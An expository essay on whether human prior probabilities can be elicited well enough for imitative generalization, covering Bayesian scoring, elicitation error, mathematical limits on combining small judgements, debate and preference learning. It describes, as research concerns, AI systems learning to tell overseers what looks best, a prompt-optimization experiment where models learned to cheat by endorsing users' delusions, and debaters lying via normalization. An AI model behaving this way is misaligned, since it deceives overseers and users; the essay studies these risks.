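# Can human priors be elicited at the scale imitation-based alignment schemes need?

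## What imitation-based alignment schemes ask people to judge

Imitation-based alignment schemes are one family of proposals in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Most current AI systems are built on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. When an ordinarily trained network is given an input unlike its examples, tendencies that come from its design and training procedure determine its output. Imitation-based schemes would replace those tendencies with human background beliefs.

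Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed the best-known scheme in 2020 as "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano, restated it in early 2021 as "imitative generalization". Both versions need people to judge the probability of a great many descriptions of how the world works, before anyone looks at the data. It is an open question whether people can do this faithfully, consistently and often enough.

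### Many rules fit the same data

Someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to guess the next. Doubling gives 16. The formula n² − n + 2 also produces 2, 4 and 8, but then gives 14. Both rules fit the three numbers, so whoever guesses 16 is relying on a sense of which rules are likely.

A neural network is in the same position on a much larger scale. Many rules fit its training data equally well, and its architecture and training process make it more likely to settle on some of them than on others. Researchers call this tendency its inductive bias. Which rule it learns hardly matters while conditions stay the same, because the rules make the same predictions, but it matters once conditions change and their predictions differ.

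Christiano argued in a companion essay, "Better priors as a safety problem", that this can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an exposition from 2022, sets out the argument. Suppose people train a system to answer questions, some of which they will never be able to check. The system could learn to answer accurately, or it could learn to give whatever answer will look best to the people in charge. Both policies earn the same reward on every question that people can check well. The second may be simpler, since it deals only with what people can verify, so a network biased towards simple rules may learn it. Christiano also worried about systems that pursue some unrelated goal and predict well only as long as good predictions serve that goal. In both cases the training data don't determine what the network learns, so the outcome depends on the network's bias.

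### Priors, likelihoods and updating

A prior is the set of probabilities a person gives to hypotheses before seeing some data. A likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. In Bayesian updating, a person multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaled numbers are the posterior, the probabilities the person should hold after seeing the data.

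A person thinks a coin is either ordinary, with a prior of 0.99, or two-headed, with a prior of 0.01, and then sees five heads in a row. An ordinary coin does that with probability 1/32 and a two-headed coin with probability 1. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives about 0.031 and 0.010, which rescale to 76% for the ordinary coin and 24% for the two-headed one. After two more heads, the two-headed coin is more likely, at 56%. Another person who saw the same seven tosses but started with a prior of one in a million for the two-headed coin would still be almost sure that the coin is ordinary.

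Logarithms are often easier to work with because they turn multiplication into addition. A hypothesis's score is then the log of its prior plus the log of its likelihood on each piece of data, and the hypothesis with the highest score has the highest posterior.

### The proposal step by step

Christiano's notation is short.

- D is a set of questions x with known answers y, for instance forecasting questions from the last few years.
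- D* is a set of new questions without answers, which may differ in kind from those in D, for instance questions about the coming years.
- Z is a background model: a text, or some other object, that states the assumptions, rules and estimates from which a person can make predictions.

If D is small, none of this machinery is necessary. A person can study D and use what they learn to answer the new questions in D*. If D* is too large for that, people can answer a random sample of it, and a network trained to predict their answers can handle the rest. The difficulty begins when D itself is too large to read, since it might hold billions of examples and a person has time for only a few pages.

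The background model replaces the reading. In the simplest version, it is a few pages of explicit forecasting methods, assumptions about the world, and guesses at a range of quantities.

1. People look at candidate background models and judge how probable each one is before the data. These are plausibility judgements, written Prior(Z). A network learns to predict them.
2. People look at a question from D together with a background model, take the background model as true, and judge how probable an answer is. These are conditional judgements, written P(y|x, Z). A second network, f, learns to predict them.
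3. A search looks for the background model with the highest value of

   log Prior(Z) + sum over D of log f(y|x, Z).

As the search moves into new territory, people supply fresh judgements there and the networks train on them. The winner of the search is Z*. People then use Z* to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A network learns to imitate those answers and then answers the rest of D*.

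The formula in the third step is the Bayesian score from the coin example, with each number replaced by a network's prediction of human judgement. It assumes that once a person has fixed a background model, the answer to one question gives no further information about the answer to another. Under that assumption, people only have to think about one item of D at a time, and the computer adds up the results.

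The route is indirect so that each network only has to handle inputs from the same pool as its training examples. If the sample is random, a network's average error on questions held back from training is a fair estimate of its average error on the rest, and people can check any single answer by working it out themselves. In the fourth step, people use Z* to generalize from D to D*, where conditions change.

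This gives assurance only about average behavior. A network that gave a disastrous answer once in ten million questions would very probably pass. Christiano agreed when readers raised this point, and regarded it as a separate robustness problem that the scheme leaves to other methods. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made the related criticism that a system may not generalize as people do even if training gives it an incentive to. *Notes on Learning the Prior* repeats this criticism with approval.

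It is also somewhat unclear whether Z is a single background model or a probability distribution over many. Read literally, the formula picks the single most probable model. Christiano wanted Z to express a range of possibilities, such as "this disease's reproduction number lies somewhere between 2 and 3, all values equally likely". Prior(Z) would then have to measure how far that distribution departs from a person's initial beliefs (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The result would match a full Bayesian update on D, but people would have to judge that divergence, which is a stranger question than how probable one model is. *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that every concrete account of the scheme still ends up with the single best Z.

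### Huskies on snow

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, works through an example in which the task is to name a dog's breed from a picture. The human labellers know what dogs are but do not know the breeds, and they have no guidebook. They have a labelled set of pictures, D, in which every husky happens to stand on snow. In the new pictures, some huskies stand on grass.

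Two instructions fit D equally well. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other gives the label "husky" to any picture with many white pixels in its lower half. A network's design need not favour the first, so an ordinarily trained network may well fail on pictures taken on grass. A person who has never heard of huskies would still find the second instruction absurd as an explanation of what a breed name means.

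Some invented numbers show how the formula uses that reaction. Suppose D holds 200 pictures of huskies, and a labeller given either description assigns the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each picture. The data add 200 × log 0.95, about −10.3, to both scores. Suppose also that people give the wolf description a prior of 1 in 50 and the snow description 1 in 5,000, whose logs are −3.9 and −8.5. The totals are −14.2 and −18.8, so the wolf description scores higher, entirely because people judged it more plausible.

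If D also included a single husky on grass, a labeller following the snow instruction might give the correct label a probability of 0.01, while one following the wolf instruction might give it 0.95. That one picture would favour the wolf description 95 to 1, almost enough to match the hundredfold difference in people's priors. A rough prior is therefore good enough when one background model predicts the data better than another, because the data soon outweigh it. But the scheme exists to handle cases where both models predict the data equally well, and there the choice depends entirely on the prior, which more data of the same kind can't correct.

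### Four kinds of human input

People supply four things in all:

- plausibility judgements: how probable is this background model, before the data?
- conditional judgements: if this background model is true, how probable is this answer to this question from D?
- candidate hypotheses: new background models, or changes to existing ones
- final labels: answers to a sample of the new questions, with Z* taken as true.

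People are asked for candidate hypotheses because searching over text is hard. A training process can calculate which small change to a network's numerical settings will improve the result, but no such calculation exists for a page of prose. Barnes therefore suggests that people write hypotheses and that a model learn to imitate how they explore. In 2021, on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Barnes added that people could demonstrate edits that make a hypothesis more plausible or fit the data better.

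Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask people for the first two kinds of judgement as numbers. Labellers would instead see two background models, or two items of data, and pick the more probable one, and a network would learn a score from their choices. Christiano similarly suggested that people might find it easier to report the ratio between two priors than either prior alone. In principle, these ratios are enough for the search, because it compares background models with one another and so needs only the differences between their log priors, which are the logs of the ratios. Comparisons could in principle also work for final labels, which have the same form as conditional judgements, but they do not obviously help with writing hypotheses.

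But a choice between two options holds less information than a ratio. The usual method turns choices into scores based on how often people pick each option. If they pick Z over Z′ nine times in ten, the fitted scores differ by log 9. That difference measures how reliably people can tell which is more probable, not how much more probable it is. Compare the instruction "a husky looks like a wolf" with "a husky looks like a wolf and often has blue eyes". The first cannot be less probable than the second, since the second requires everything the first does and more. Careful judges will pick the first every time, so the fitted gap will be enormous, though the true ratio might be close to one. The order alone was enough in the husky example because the data favored neither option. In general, the formula has to weigh a difference in prior against a difference in fit, so the size of the gap matters.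 Ratios would preserve the size, but people would again have to provide numbers.

### How many judgements, and how exact

Neither Christiano nor Barnes says how many judgements the scheme would take. Barnes's version works if the models can learn the human judgements "given plenty of IID samples", meaning independent samples from the same distribution. In *Notes on Learning the Prior*, the number depends on the search method, since people, or models of people, have to score only the background models that the search visits.

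People could not make all these judgements themselves. If D contains one million questions and each conditional judgement takes 30 seconds, scoring one background model by hand would take about 8,300 hours, or four working years. Searching through 10,000 candidates would take about 42,000 working years. The scheme therefore depends on surrogates, which are models trained to predict people's judgements and used in their place. How many human judgements it takes to train a good surrogate, and how good a surrogate can get, are empirical questions.

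Scale also makes the scheme sensitive to small errors that all point the same way, because they accumulate with every item in D, while random errors would mostly cancel. Suppose a surrogate overstates the probability of the right answer by a tenth of one percent whenever people use one background model, and makes no such error with its rival. Over 10,000 questions, the errors multiply to a factor of about 22,000 in favour of the first model, more than enough to outweigh the hundredfold prior in the husky example.

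*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) is the closest work to a general theory of how many judgments are needed. It extends the standard mathematical account of how many examples a learner needs to cover how many proxies for its designers' wishes a learner must see before it does well on the rest of the family. Each proxy has its own measure of error, source of examples and threshold for acceptable performance. The guarantees depend on assumptions about how the seen and unseen proxies relate. The paper does not cover human priors and gives no figure for them, but a sample-size argument for imitative generalization would probably need similar assumptions about how the background models that people have judged relate to the ones they have not.

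### Fidelity, calibration and coherence

Number is only half of the problem, since a stated probability can also be a bad one, and in more than one way.

Fidelity means that the stated probability matches what the person believes. Someone who thinks a claim is 60% likely but writes 90% to look knowledgeable has given an unfaithful answer, whether or not the claim is true.

People are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so events they give 90% should occur nine times in ten. People can be sincere and still badly calibrated. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019), a review of methods for turning experts' knowledge into probabilities, reports studies in which people gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the true value, but perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges did.

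A person's probabilities are coherent if together they obey the laws of probability. For example, the probability of "fewer than 60" has to equal the probability of "50 to 59" plus the probability of "fewer than 50". O'Hagan tested this on participants in a training course, who estimated how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw "fewer than 60" as a single category gave it 0.077 on average, while those who saw it split in two gave the parts 0.104 in total. The sample was small and different people saw the two versions, so this is only a hint that the wording of a question can change the probabilities people give.

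Fidelity is the hardest to check. Researchers can test calibration against events and coherence against arithmetic, but they have no independent measure of a belief to compare the stated number with. The only way to measure what a person believes is to elicit it, by asking questions or observing choices, and a second elicitation is open to the same doubts as the first. O'Hagan writes that nobody can say which of the leading protocols captures experts' beliefs most accurately. The main reason O'Hagan gives is practical. A proper test would need many real experts, random assignment to protocols and enough questions to repeat the comparison, and researchers have regarded that as unworkable.

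An older and more radical doubt is that people may have no exact number in mind to report. Phillips (1970), in *The 'true probability' problem*, treats a probability judgement as a feeling of uncertainty that internal decision processes translate into a number. On that view the number cannot be wrong, though memory, experience and the task can affect it. Even sincere answers leave gaps, because an expert's few statements never determine a complete probability distribution (Oakley and O'Hagan, 2007). Analysts usually fill in the rest with a convenient standard curve, which makes the expert's beliefs fit its shape.

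The safety argument for imitative generalization depends on the elicited numbers being faithful to what people believe, because the system is supposed to generalize from human beliefs. If the numbers come from the layout of a questionnaire, the system generalizes from that layout instead.

The sum in the formula is a Bayesian score only if its parts are coherent, meaning that they behave like probabilities. If people rate a detailed background model as more probable than a vaguer one that it contains, perhaps because detail makes a better story, the search will tend to select elaborate models.

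The answers in D provide some check on the calibration of conditional judgements, because a background model that leads people to confident wrong answers gets a low score. Plausibility judgements lack this check because a background model is a single object, and nobody can count how often models like it turn out to be true unless they break it into smaller claims of a kind people can test.

Some readers of the proposal objected that people assign poor priors even to simple statements, which is why science is necessary. The reply was that science mostly works by collecting more data, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit the data. The other part of the reply was that no better prior is available than that of a person with good assistance, who can always defer to the network's prior if it seems better. This is a fair argument that some human prior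 is unavoidable, but it doesn't establish that people can write theirs down.

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists "idiosyncratic priors" among the causes of systematic error in human raters, along with limited attention and cognitive biases. It assumes that the quality of a system's outputs is knowable in principle and measures raters against it. The agenda therefore treats a rater's idiosyncratic prior as a defect to remove, whereas imitative generalization would copy it. The remedies it proposes to study include giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters, combining several raters' answers and letting raters talk before they decide. These are meant to make ratings more accurate, but they could easily make them less faithful to any one person's beliefs. Anyone who used them for imitative generalization would first have to decide whose prior the system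 should learn.

### Where the proposal stands

Barnes's 2021 post describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. On the AXRP podcast that year, Barnes did not think there was "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", though the direction seemed right.

One difficulty Barnes described there concerns what people have to judge. A background model could consist of a single instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. It would fit D very well, but people would again be trusting a network on new questions. Only a low plausibility judgement would keep it from being chosen. People would have to mark it down enough for a background model that sets out the network's knowledge in readable form to beat it, and it is hard to say how much that is.

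The size of Z is a second difficulty. A few pages of text can support only predictions about as good as those of a person who has read a few pages. To do better, Z has to hold far more, and Christiano first imagined something like a library, perhaps much larger than the network. People would consult it with the help of AI systems, for example by judging a debate between two of them about what the library implies. About a year later, Christiano instead described a Z roughly as large as the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and reflecting their structure. In 2022 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on the same problem, called this a likely endpoint. Christiano also set aside, for the time being, the problem that people have limited time, and considered a person free to study all of Z in detail.

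Barnes had already suggested that such an object might be a neural network with notes attached to its parts, such as a note that one unit detects dogs' ears. People would judge whether the notes and the wiring make sense together. If the unit marked "husky" took its input from the snow detector and ignored ears, tail and fur, they could reject the combination. This is very different from judging a page of plain assumptions. Whether anyone can judge something so large by making many small judgements is partly a mathematical question.

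Recent work has mostly mentioned imitative generalization in passing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long survey from Google DeepMind, describes it in a single sentence, as one possible approach if better human oversight isn't enough.

The closest experiment had a different purpose. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) studied what systems learn when their reward has a flaw they can exploit. The experiment adjusted a model's written instructions rather than its weights. One language model attempted many tasks, a second used the attempts and their rewards to propose better instructions, and the cycle repeated with the best instructions so far. In each of three settings, the reward favoured some form of cheating, such as agreeing with the delusions of trusting users. The instructions that produced frequent cheating described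 it in plain English in a significant majority of cases. Models that learned to cheat through ordinary training mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When a language model deleted the passages describing the cheating from the instructions, cheating fell and performance on the intended goal rose.

A reader who commented on the post saw "big similarities to imitative generalization" and knew of no empirical work on the latter. The methods are indeed similar, since the instructions play the part of Z and the search improves them according to how well their user performs. The results are encouraging about whether a search can find a useful Z in readable prose, but Biddulph and colleagues had two reservations. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary training did. And after editing, innocent-looking remnants of the instructions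 sometimes still caused cheating. For example, advice to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model endorse users' beliefs with pseudoscience. A person asked to judge the plausibility of the instructions could easily have approved that advice. The experiment did not test the human prior, however, because no one was asked to make that judgment. A language model used the instructions, the search had no term for plausibility, and the editing came afterwards.

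## Mathematical limits on building one prior from many small judgements

Nobody can read all of a background model long enough to fill a library, let alone say how probable it is. People can judge single statements from it, or a few together, and a formula must then combine those judgements into one number, Prior(Z). Several obstacles to this are mathematical and would remain even if every judgement were sincere and nearly exact.

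### Small errors in a long list

The most direct reading of Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true. Suppose Z has 1,000 independent statements and a person gives each a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is then 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. A number this small is not a problem in itself, because the search only compares background models with one another. Errors in the individual judgements are more of a worry. If the person had given each statement 0.985, the product would have been about 3 in 10 million. An error of half a percentage point per statement, which few people would notice in their own judgements, changes the result by a factor of about 160.

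These errors are easier to follow as sums of natural log probabilities, measured in nats. One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The slip is 0.005 nats per statement, which adds up to about 5.1 nats over the whole list. The total is this large because the errors are all in the same direction, as with a surrogate's errors over D. Random errors of the same typical size would put the total off by only about 0.16 nats, which changes the probability by less than 20%.

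Comparing models removes some of this. When two background models share 990 of their 1,000 statements, errors on the shared statements affect both equally, so only the other ten in each matter to the comparison. Comparison doesn't help when the models differ in length. A person who rates every statement half a percentage point too low reduces the log probability of a 2,000-statement model by 5 nats more than that of a 1,000-statement model, so slight pessimism about each statement becomes a strong preference for short models. When people judge a conjunction as a whole, they often rate it too highly instead. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that a single statement that is certainly false, such as a contradiction, makes the whole product zero.

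### Statements that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the statements are independent, and many statements in a real background model would not be. If the 1,000 statements were either all true or all false, the probability that all were true would be 0.99 instead of 0.00004. Other dependencies could put it anywhere from 0 to 0.99. It would be 0, for example, if a person gave each statement 0.99 but was sure that at least one was false.

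When the statements are dependent, the exact probability of the whole list is the probability of the first statement, times the probability of the second if the first is true, times the probability of the third if the first two are true, and so on. For 1,000 statements, this takes only 1,000 judgements, but the last requires someone to judge how probable one statement is given 999 others, and nobody can hold 999 statements in mind.

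Geoffrey Irving looked for a way around this in notes written in January 2021, later published with comments by Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger as *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022). He hoped that judgements about a few statements at a time might be enough. The "n-way assumption" is that the probability of Z can be computed from the joint probabilities of all sets of n statements, for some small fixed n. Irving offered it as a vague idea and did not say how the computation would work.

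The assumption is true for some kinds of belief. If a person's uncertainty about a set of quantities follows a multivariate normal distribution (the many-variable version of the bell curve), then the averages, the spreads and the pairwise correlations determine the entire distribution. Judgements about two quantities at a time would then be enough, however many quantities there were.

For statements that are either true or false, though, it fails in very simple cases. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample with three statements about the next roll of a fair four-sided die: it will be 1 or 2, it will be 1 or 3, and it will be 1 or 4. Each has probability 1/2. Any two of them are both true only if the die shows 1, in which case all three are true, so each pair has probability 1/4 and so does the whole list. If the third statement is changed to "it will be 2 or 3", each statement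 still has probability 1/2, and each pair still has probability 1/4 because exactly one number satisfies any two of them. But no number satisfies all three, so the whole list has probability zero. Somebody who knew only the single and pairwise probabilities could not tell the two lists apart.

Judging larger sets of statements does not solve this problem. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed n times. For each toss, one statement says that it lands heads, and one further statement says whether the total number of heads is odd or even. Any n of these n + 1 statements are independent, so judgements about n or fewer of them are the same whether the last statement says "odd" or "even". But all n + 1 statements can be true together in only one of those two cases.

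### How far off pairwise judgements can be

The die and coin examples are small, but mathematicians have worked out how bad the problem can get in a long list. Suppose a person has judged all 499,500 pairs of the 1,000 statements at 0.99 and found each pair independent, which would take about two working years at 30 seconds a pair. The probability that all 1,000 statements are true could still be as high as 0.09, according to a formula in Berend, Ernst and colleagues (2024), *Exact expressions for the maximal probability*. That is about 2,000 times the figure for full independence.

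This figure comes from a peculiar belief in which every statement in the list is true with probability 0.09, exactly eleven statements picked at random are false with probability 0.90, and exactly ten are false with probability 0.01. A different belief with the same single and pairwise probabilities has six false statements with probability 0.31, ten with probability 0.38 and fourteen with probability 0.31, so the whole list is never true. A complete and perfectly accurate set of pairwise judgements therefore leaves the probability that the whole list is true anywhere from 0 to 0.09.

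Asking about larger groups of statements lowers the maximum. *The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1* (Peled, Yadin and Yehudayoff, 2008) shows that an upper bound from earlier work by Benjamini and colleagues is close to the true maximum over a wide range of cases. For this list, the bound is 0.016 if every group of four is independent, about 0.0007 for groups of ten, and 0.00007 for groups of twenty, which is within a factor of two of the value under full independence. But a thousand statements contain about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of twenty.

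These results describe the worst case. Probably nobody has ever believed that exactly eleven of a thousand statements are false without having any idea which, and ordinary beliefs may be much better behaved. But the results show that the small judgements alone do not guarantee this, so any guarantee has to come from a further assumption about how beliefs are structured.

### Irving's argument from smoothly varying statements

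An obvious further assumption is that each statement depends on only a few others, so that a map of those links would be enough to compute the whole. Irving argued that this can't be right for a background model written by a neural network, and gave a list of statements as an example. The first describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog with a wolfish look. The second replaces "looks quite like" a wolf with "very similar to" one, and the third also changes "large" to "big". The list continues in small steps to "Tomatoes are usually red." Suppose each statement has probability 0.9. The husky statements mean almost the same thing, so the probability that they are all true is still about 0.9, however many there are. Adding the tomato statement lowers this to about 0.81. Treating four husky statements and the tomato statement as independent would give 0.59, and with a hundred rewordings of the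 husky statement the product would be close to zero, even though the rewordings add almost no new information.

Networks that generate text typically represent sentences as points in a continuous space, so a path of small steps leads from any sentence to any other. Each statement on the path is closely related to more statements than any small fixed limit would allow. The path also has no natural place to divide it into separate topics, since a statement near the cut would be related to both sides. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an early experiment in which Bowman and colleagues generated such paths with a real network. The intermediate sentences were almost always grammatical and usually stayed on topic for a few steps, but sometimes the meaning flipped, as when one path went from "i can't do it" straight to "i can do it". A background model that asserted every sentence on that path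 would contradict itself and have a prior of zero. One remedy, which Irving had already suggested for other reasons, is to let the network attach a probability to each statement.

Irving's argument rules out the simplest assumptions about dependence, but leaves open whether a better choice of questions would work. People handle dependence every day by finding a small set of statements whose connections are simple enough to think through. Irving hoped that a protocol could do the same by picking statements that isolate the dependence between two others. But a dishonest advocate who is free to choose the statements can pick ones that look independent and are not, multiply their probabilities, and argue that the whole set is far less likely than it is.

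### Whether debate could fill the gap

Shah thought existing methods might already be enough. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In Shah's version, the question is the probability of Z. One system estimates it at 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half of the text and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other system puts the second figure at 10⁻¹¹. They split the disputed half again and repeat the process until they disagree only about the probability of a single sentence, which the judge can decide.

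Irving replied that the human does very little in this debate, because the systems split the text and the human sees only one or two statements at the end. For that to be enough to recover the probability of the whole text, something like the n-way assumption would have to be true for two statements. Shah conceded that the last step is harder than it looks, because the disputed sentence has to be judged given all the rest of Z. But Shah saw this as an ordinary debate in which the systems quote from a large document, and asked why it should be harder than any other. Irving answered that a checkable debate can exist for some questions and not for others. Neither could write down what the debates would look like, and Irving took this as some evidence that a workable protocol may not exist, or would at least take work to find.

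Probabilities have to add up to one across all the alternatives, but any single debate covers only a few of them. Suppose a fact has 1,000 rival explanations, and a system argues for a probability of 1 in 100 for whichever one is under discussion. Each claim sounds modest, but together the probabilities add up to ten. Irving called this strategy "lie via normalization" and thought learning the prior could do better than debate here, because it would have to estimate the total. It could sample explanations at random, find that their average probability is far too high for their number, and lower the system's figures.

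Hubinger proposed a related check, which would let an opponent in one debate cite what the system would have said in another. Irving had borrowed an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it does not. A system asked about the two policies in separate conversations could recommend both without anyone noticing. Hubinger's check would catch any contradiction that fits into a short exchange but, as Hubinger pointed out, not an inconsistency spread across so many answers that no short summary can show it to a person.

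Shah also asked what happens as the systems become more capable, since a sufficiently clever one should eventually find arguments that exploit any assumption that isn't exactly true. Shah suggested that perhaps no such arguments exist or something blocks them, that a slightly wrong prior might do no harm in practice, or that people could consider larger sets of statements as the systems improve. Irving favoured a weaker form of the first possibility, and compared it to a numerically stable computer program. Such a program rounds its numbers, so its arithmetic isn't exact, but the rounding error stays within a known bound for every input, however cleverly chosen. A prior built from small judgements might have a similar safety margin, but working out how large to make it would first require knowing how the n-way assumption fails, which nobody seems to have worked out. Irving's other answer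 was that the scheme might not work.

In a later comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving still found it hard to see how a system could communicate statistical knowledge to people without some simplifying assumption. That left two routes to safety. The gap between the simplified probabilities and what the system detects could be smaller than the available margin, or researchers could find a way to make networks report what they have learned and then let them act only on the part that people can interpret.

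### How exact the prior has to be

The size of the margin depends on how much error the search can tolerate. Suppose the difference in log prior between two background models, as estimated from people's judgements, is off by e nats. The search will pick the wrong model only if the correct scores are less than e apart. If people find the two models equally plausible, the correct scores differ only in how well the models fit the data, so the error can change the choice only if the fits differ by less than e.

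This is fairly reassuring when the data distinguish between the hypotheses. In the earlier example, a single picture of a husky on grass shifted the odds by a factor of 95, or 4.6 nats, so the 5-nat error from the list of 1,000 statements is only slightly larger than the effect of one such picture. More generally, if no log prior is off by more than e, the winner's correct score is at most 2e below the best available. When the data don't distinguish between the hypotheses, as with the original husky pictures, any error larger than the true difference in prior can decide the outcome.

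The reasoning so far concerns the error between two hypotheses. A search compares many hypotheses and keeps the one with the highest score, which favours those that people happened to overrate. If a million candidates are equally good and the errors in their log priors are independent and normally distributed, the largest error will on average be almost five standard deviations above zero. With a standard deviation of 1 nat, which is respectable accuracy for this kind of judgement, the winner will look about 130 times more probable than it should. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

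The effect grows slowly with the size of the search. The largest of 10,000 errors averages just under four standard deviations, and the largest of a billion about six. The effect shrinks when the candidates differ in quality, because merit then explains more of the winner's lead. If the correct scores have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the same as the errors, the winner of a million is overrated by about 3.4 nats on average. If they have a standard deviation of 5 nats, it is overrated by about one. Accidental errors are therefore most dangerous among candidates that are hard to tell apart, and those are also the candidates for which the scheme relies on the prior.

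Real errors would not be independent. Two background models that share most of their text will share most of their errors, so a million variations on one idea count as far fewer than a million independent draws. But shared errors have causes. If people tend to overrate confident prose, for instance, a search over a million candidates will drift towards confident prose. An inexpensive partial remedy for accidental errors is to have new people judge the finalists. Their accidental errors did not affect the selection, so on average those errors will not favour the winner. But the new judges would overrate confident prose as much as the first group did.

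### What comparisons can recover

All of this treats people's judgements as numbers, but Barnes would only ask people which of two background models is more probable. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of picking Z over Z′ depends only on the difference between their scores.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so people's choices cannot determine that constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The search for Z* can ignore the constant for the same reason, but it needs a chain of comparisons that links all the candidates. If people compare models of the economy only with each other, and do the same for models of disease, each group has its own unknown constant, and the comparisons don't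 determine how the best model in one group compares with the best in the other.

The same problem is worse for comparisons between items of data, because the unknown constant may differ between background models and the formula sums it over all of D. The fix is to require the probabilities of all possible answers to a question to sum to one. This is easy to do when the possible answers are dog breeds, but much harder when the question is open-ended.

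The Bradley–Terry model may also be wrong about how people choose. If people usually pick model A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee and colleagues proved that fitting Bradley–Terry anyway gives the scores whose predictions are closest to the real choice frequencies, averaged over the pairs in the data, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. In a search, the fitted prior would therefore depend partly on which pairs the search happened to show people.

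The scale of the scores is harder to recover than the constant. If a person always picks the more probable option, their choices reveal only a perfect ranking. Three hypotheses with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 produce the same choices as three with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) proves more generally that, without noise in the answers, any transformation of a person's beliefs that preserves their order fits the data equally well.

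Noise in a person's choices helps show how far apart two probabilities are, because mistakes are more common when the probabilities are close. But an analyst has to know how noisy the person is to work out the distance from the rate of mistakes. Suppose a person compares two hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and picks the first as more probable 84% of the time. If each choice reflects the difference between the probabilities the person assigns plus a normally distributed error, that difference equals the error's standard deviation. The same choices therefore imply probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.75 and 0.25 if it is 0.5.

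The unknown scale matters here because the formula adds the log prior to a log likelihood, and the two have to be in the same units. For many other purposes it is harmless, since changing the units doesn't change which option is best. Suppose people pick Z over Z′ nine times in ten, which gives a fitted gap of log 9, or about 2.2, while Z′ fits the data better by 3 nats. If one unit of fitted score equals one nat, Z′ has the higher total by 0.8 nats. If people are noisier than the model assumes and one unit equals two nats, the prior favours Z by 4.4 nats, and Z has the higher total by 1.4 nats.

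The missing unit has to come from something other than the choices. One possible source is comparison with chance events of known probability. If people find a background model about as probable as ten heads in a row, its log prior is about −6.9. Another possible source is the time people take to answer. In the drift-diffusion model, a psychological theory of decision-making, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary and then chooses. Someone with a strong leaning and a low boundary can make the same choices as someone with a weak leaning and a high boundary, but will make them faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this difference in speed to estimate the boundary from response times alone. It tests the method on simulated choices and an existing dataset of people's choices between payments at different times. Those choices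 express preferences, and response times for plausibility judgements may not behave the same way.

### Learning a whole distribution from rankings

Comparisons can recover a good deal, given an assumption about the noise. Mikkola and colleagues set out to learn a person's complete belief about several quantities, including how they depend on one another, from rankings alone, partly because people are bad at stating correlations directly. Someone who ranks whole combinations (such as an income, a house size and a location) reveals correlations without having to state them.

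The person sees a handful of combinations and ranks them from most to least probable. The method assumes that the person perceives the log probability of each combination plus random noise. It represents the belief as a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. It then adjusts the network until the observed rankings become likely. With few rankings, the network tends to concentrate all its probability on a few points or move it to regions where the rankings provide no information. To prevent this, the method adds a term that rewards the network for placing probability on the top-ranked combinations. A limiting result justifies this term. Under the assumed noise, a person who picked the combination that seemed most probable from an unlimited, evenly spread selection would in effect be sampling from their own belief.

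The main tests used simulated experts with known beliefs about 2 to 20 quantities. Each expert ranked five combinations at a time and gave 100 rankings per quantity. The tests compared the flow with a simpler method that fitted a separate bell curve to each quantity from the same rankings. Error was measured by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the estimated probability would have to move to match the truth. The flow had lower error in every test, and for 20 quantities its error was 4.55, compared with 11.07 for the bell curves. But the flow was less accurate with shorter rankings. On a two-dimensional belief with 100 questions, its error was 0.17 when the expert ranked five combinations at a time and 0.70 when the expert only compared two.

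In a final test, a language model (Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024) replaced the expert and gave 220 rankings of imaginary Californian districts, described by eight features of their housing and population. The method estimated an average of 6.3 rooms per household with the extra term and 125 without it, compared with 5.4 in census data. The estimated population of a district was about twice the true figure. The language model's actual prior is unknown, so the agreement with the census is only indirect evidence that the method captured it.

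In their follow-up paper, *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) estimate a person's belief from pairwise comparisons alone. They start with the distribution of the options that win, which resembles the belief but is flatter because less probable options sometimes win. They proved that the slope of the log belief at each point equals the slope of the log winner distribution times a correction factor that varies between points, and they derived a formula for that factor. Their method learns the winner distribution with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and then undoes the flattening.

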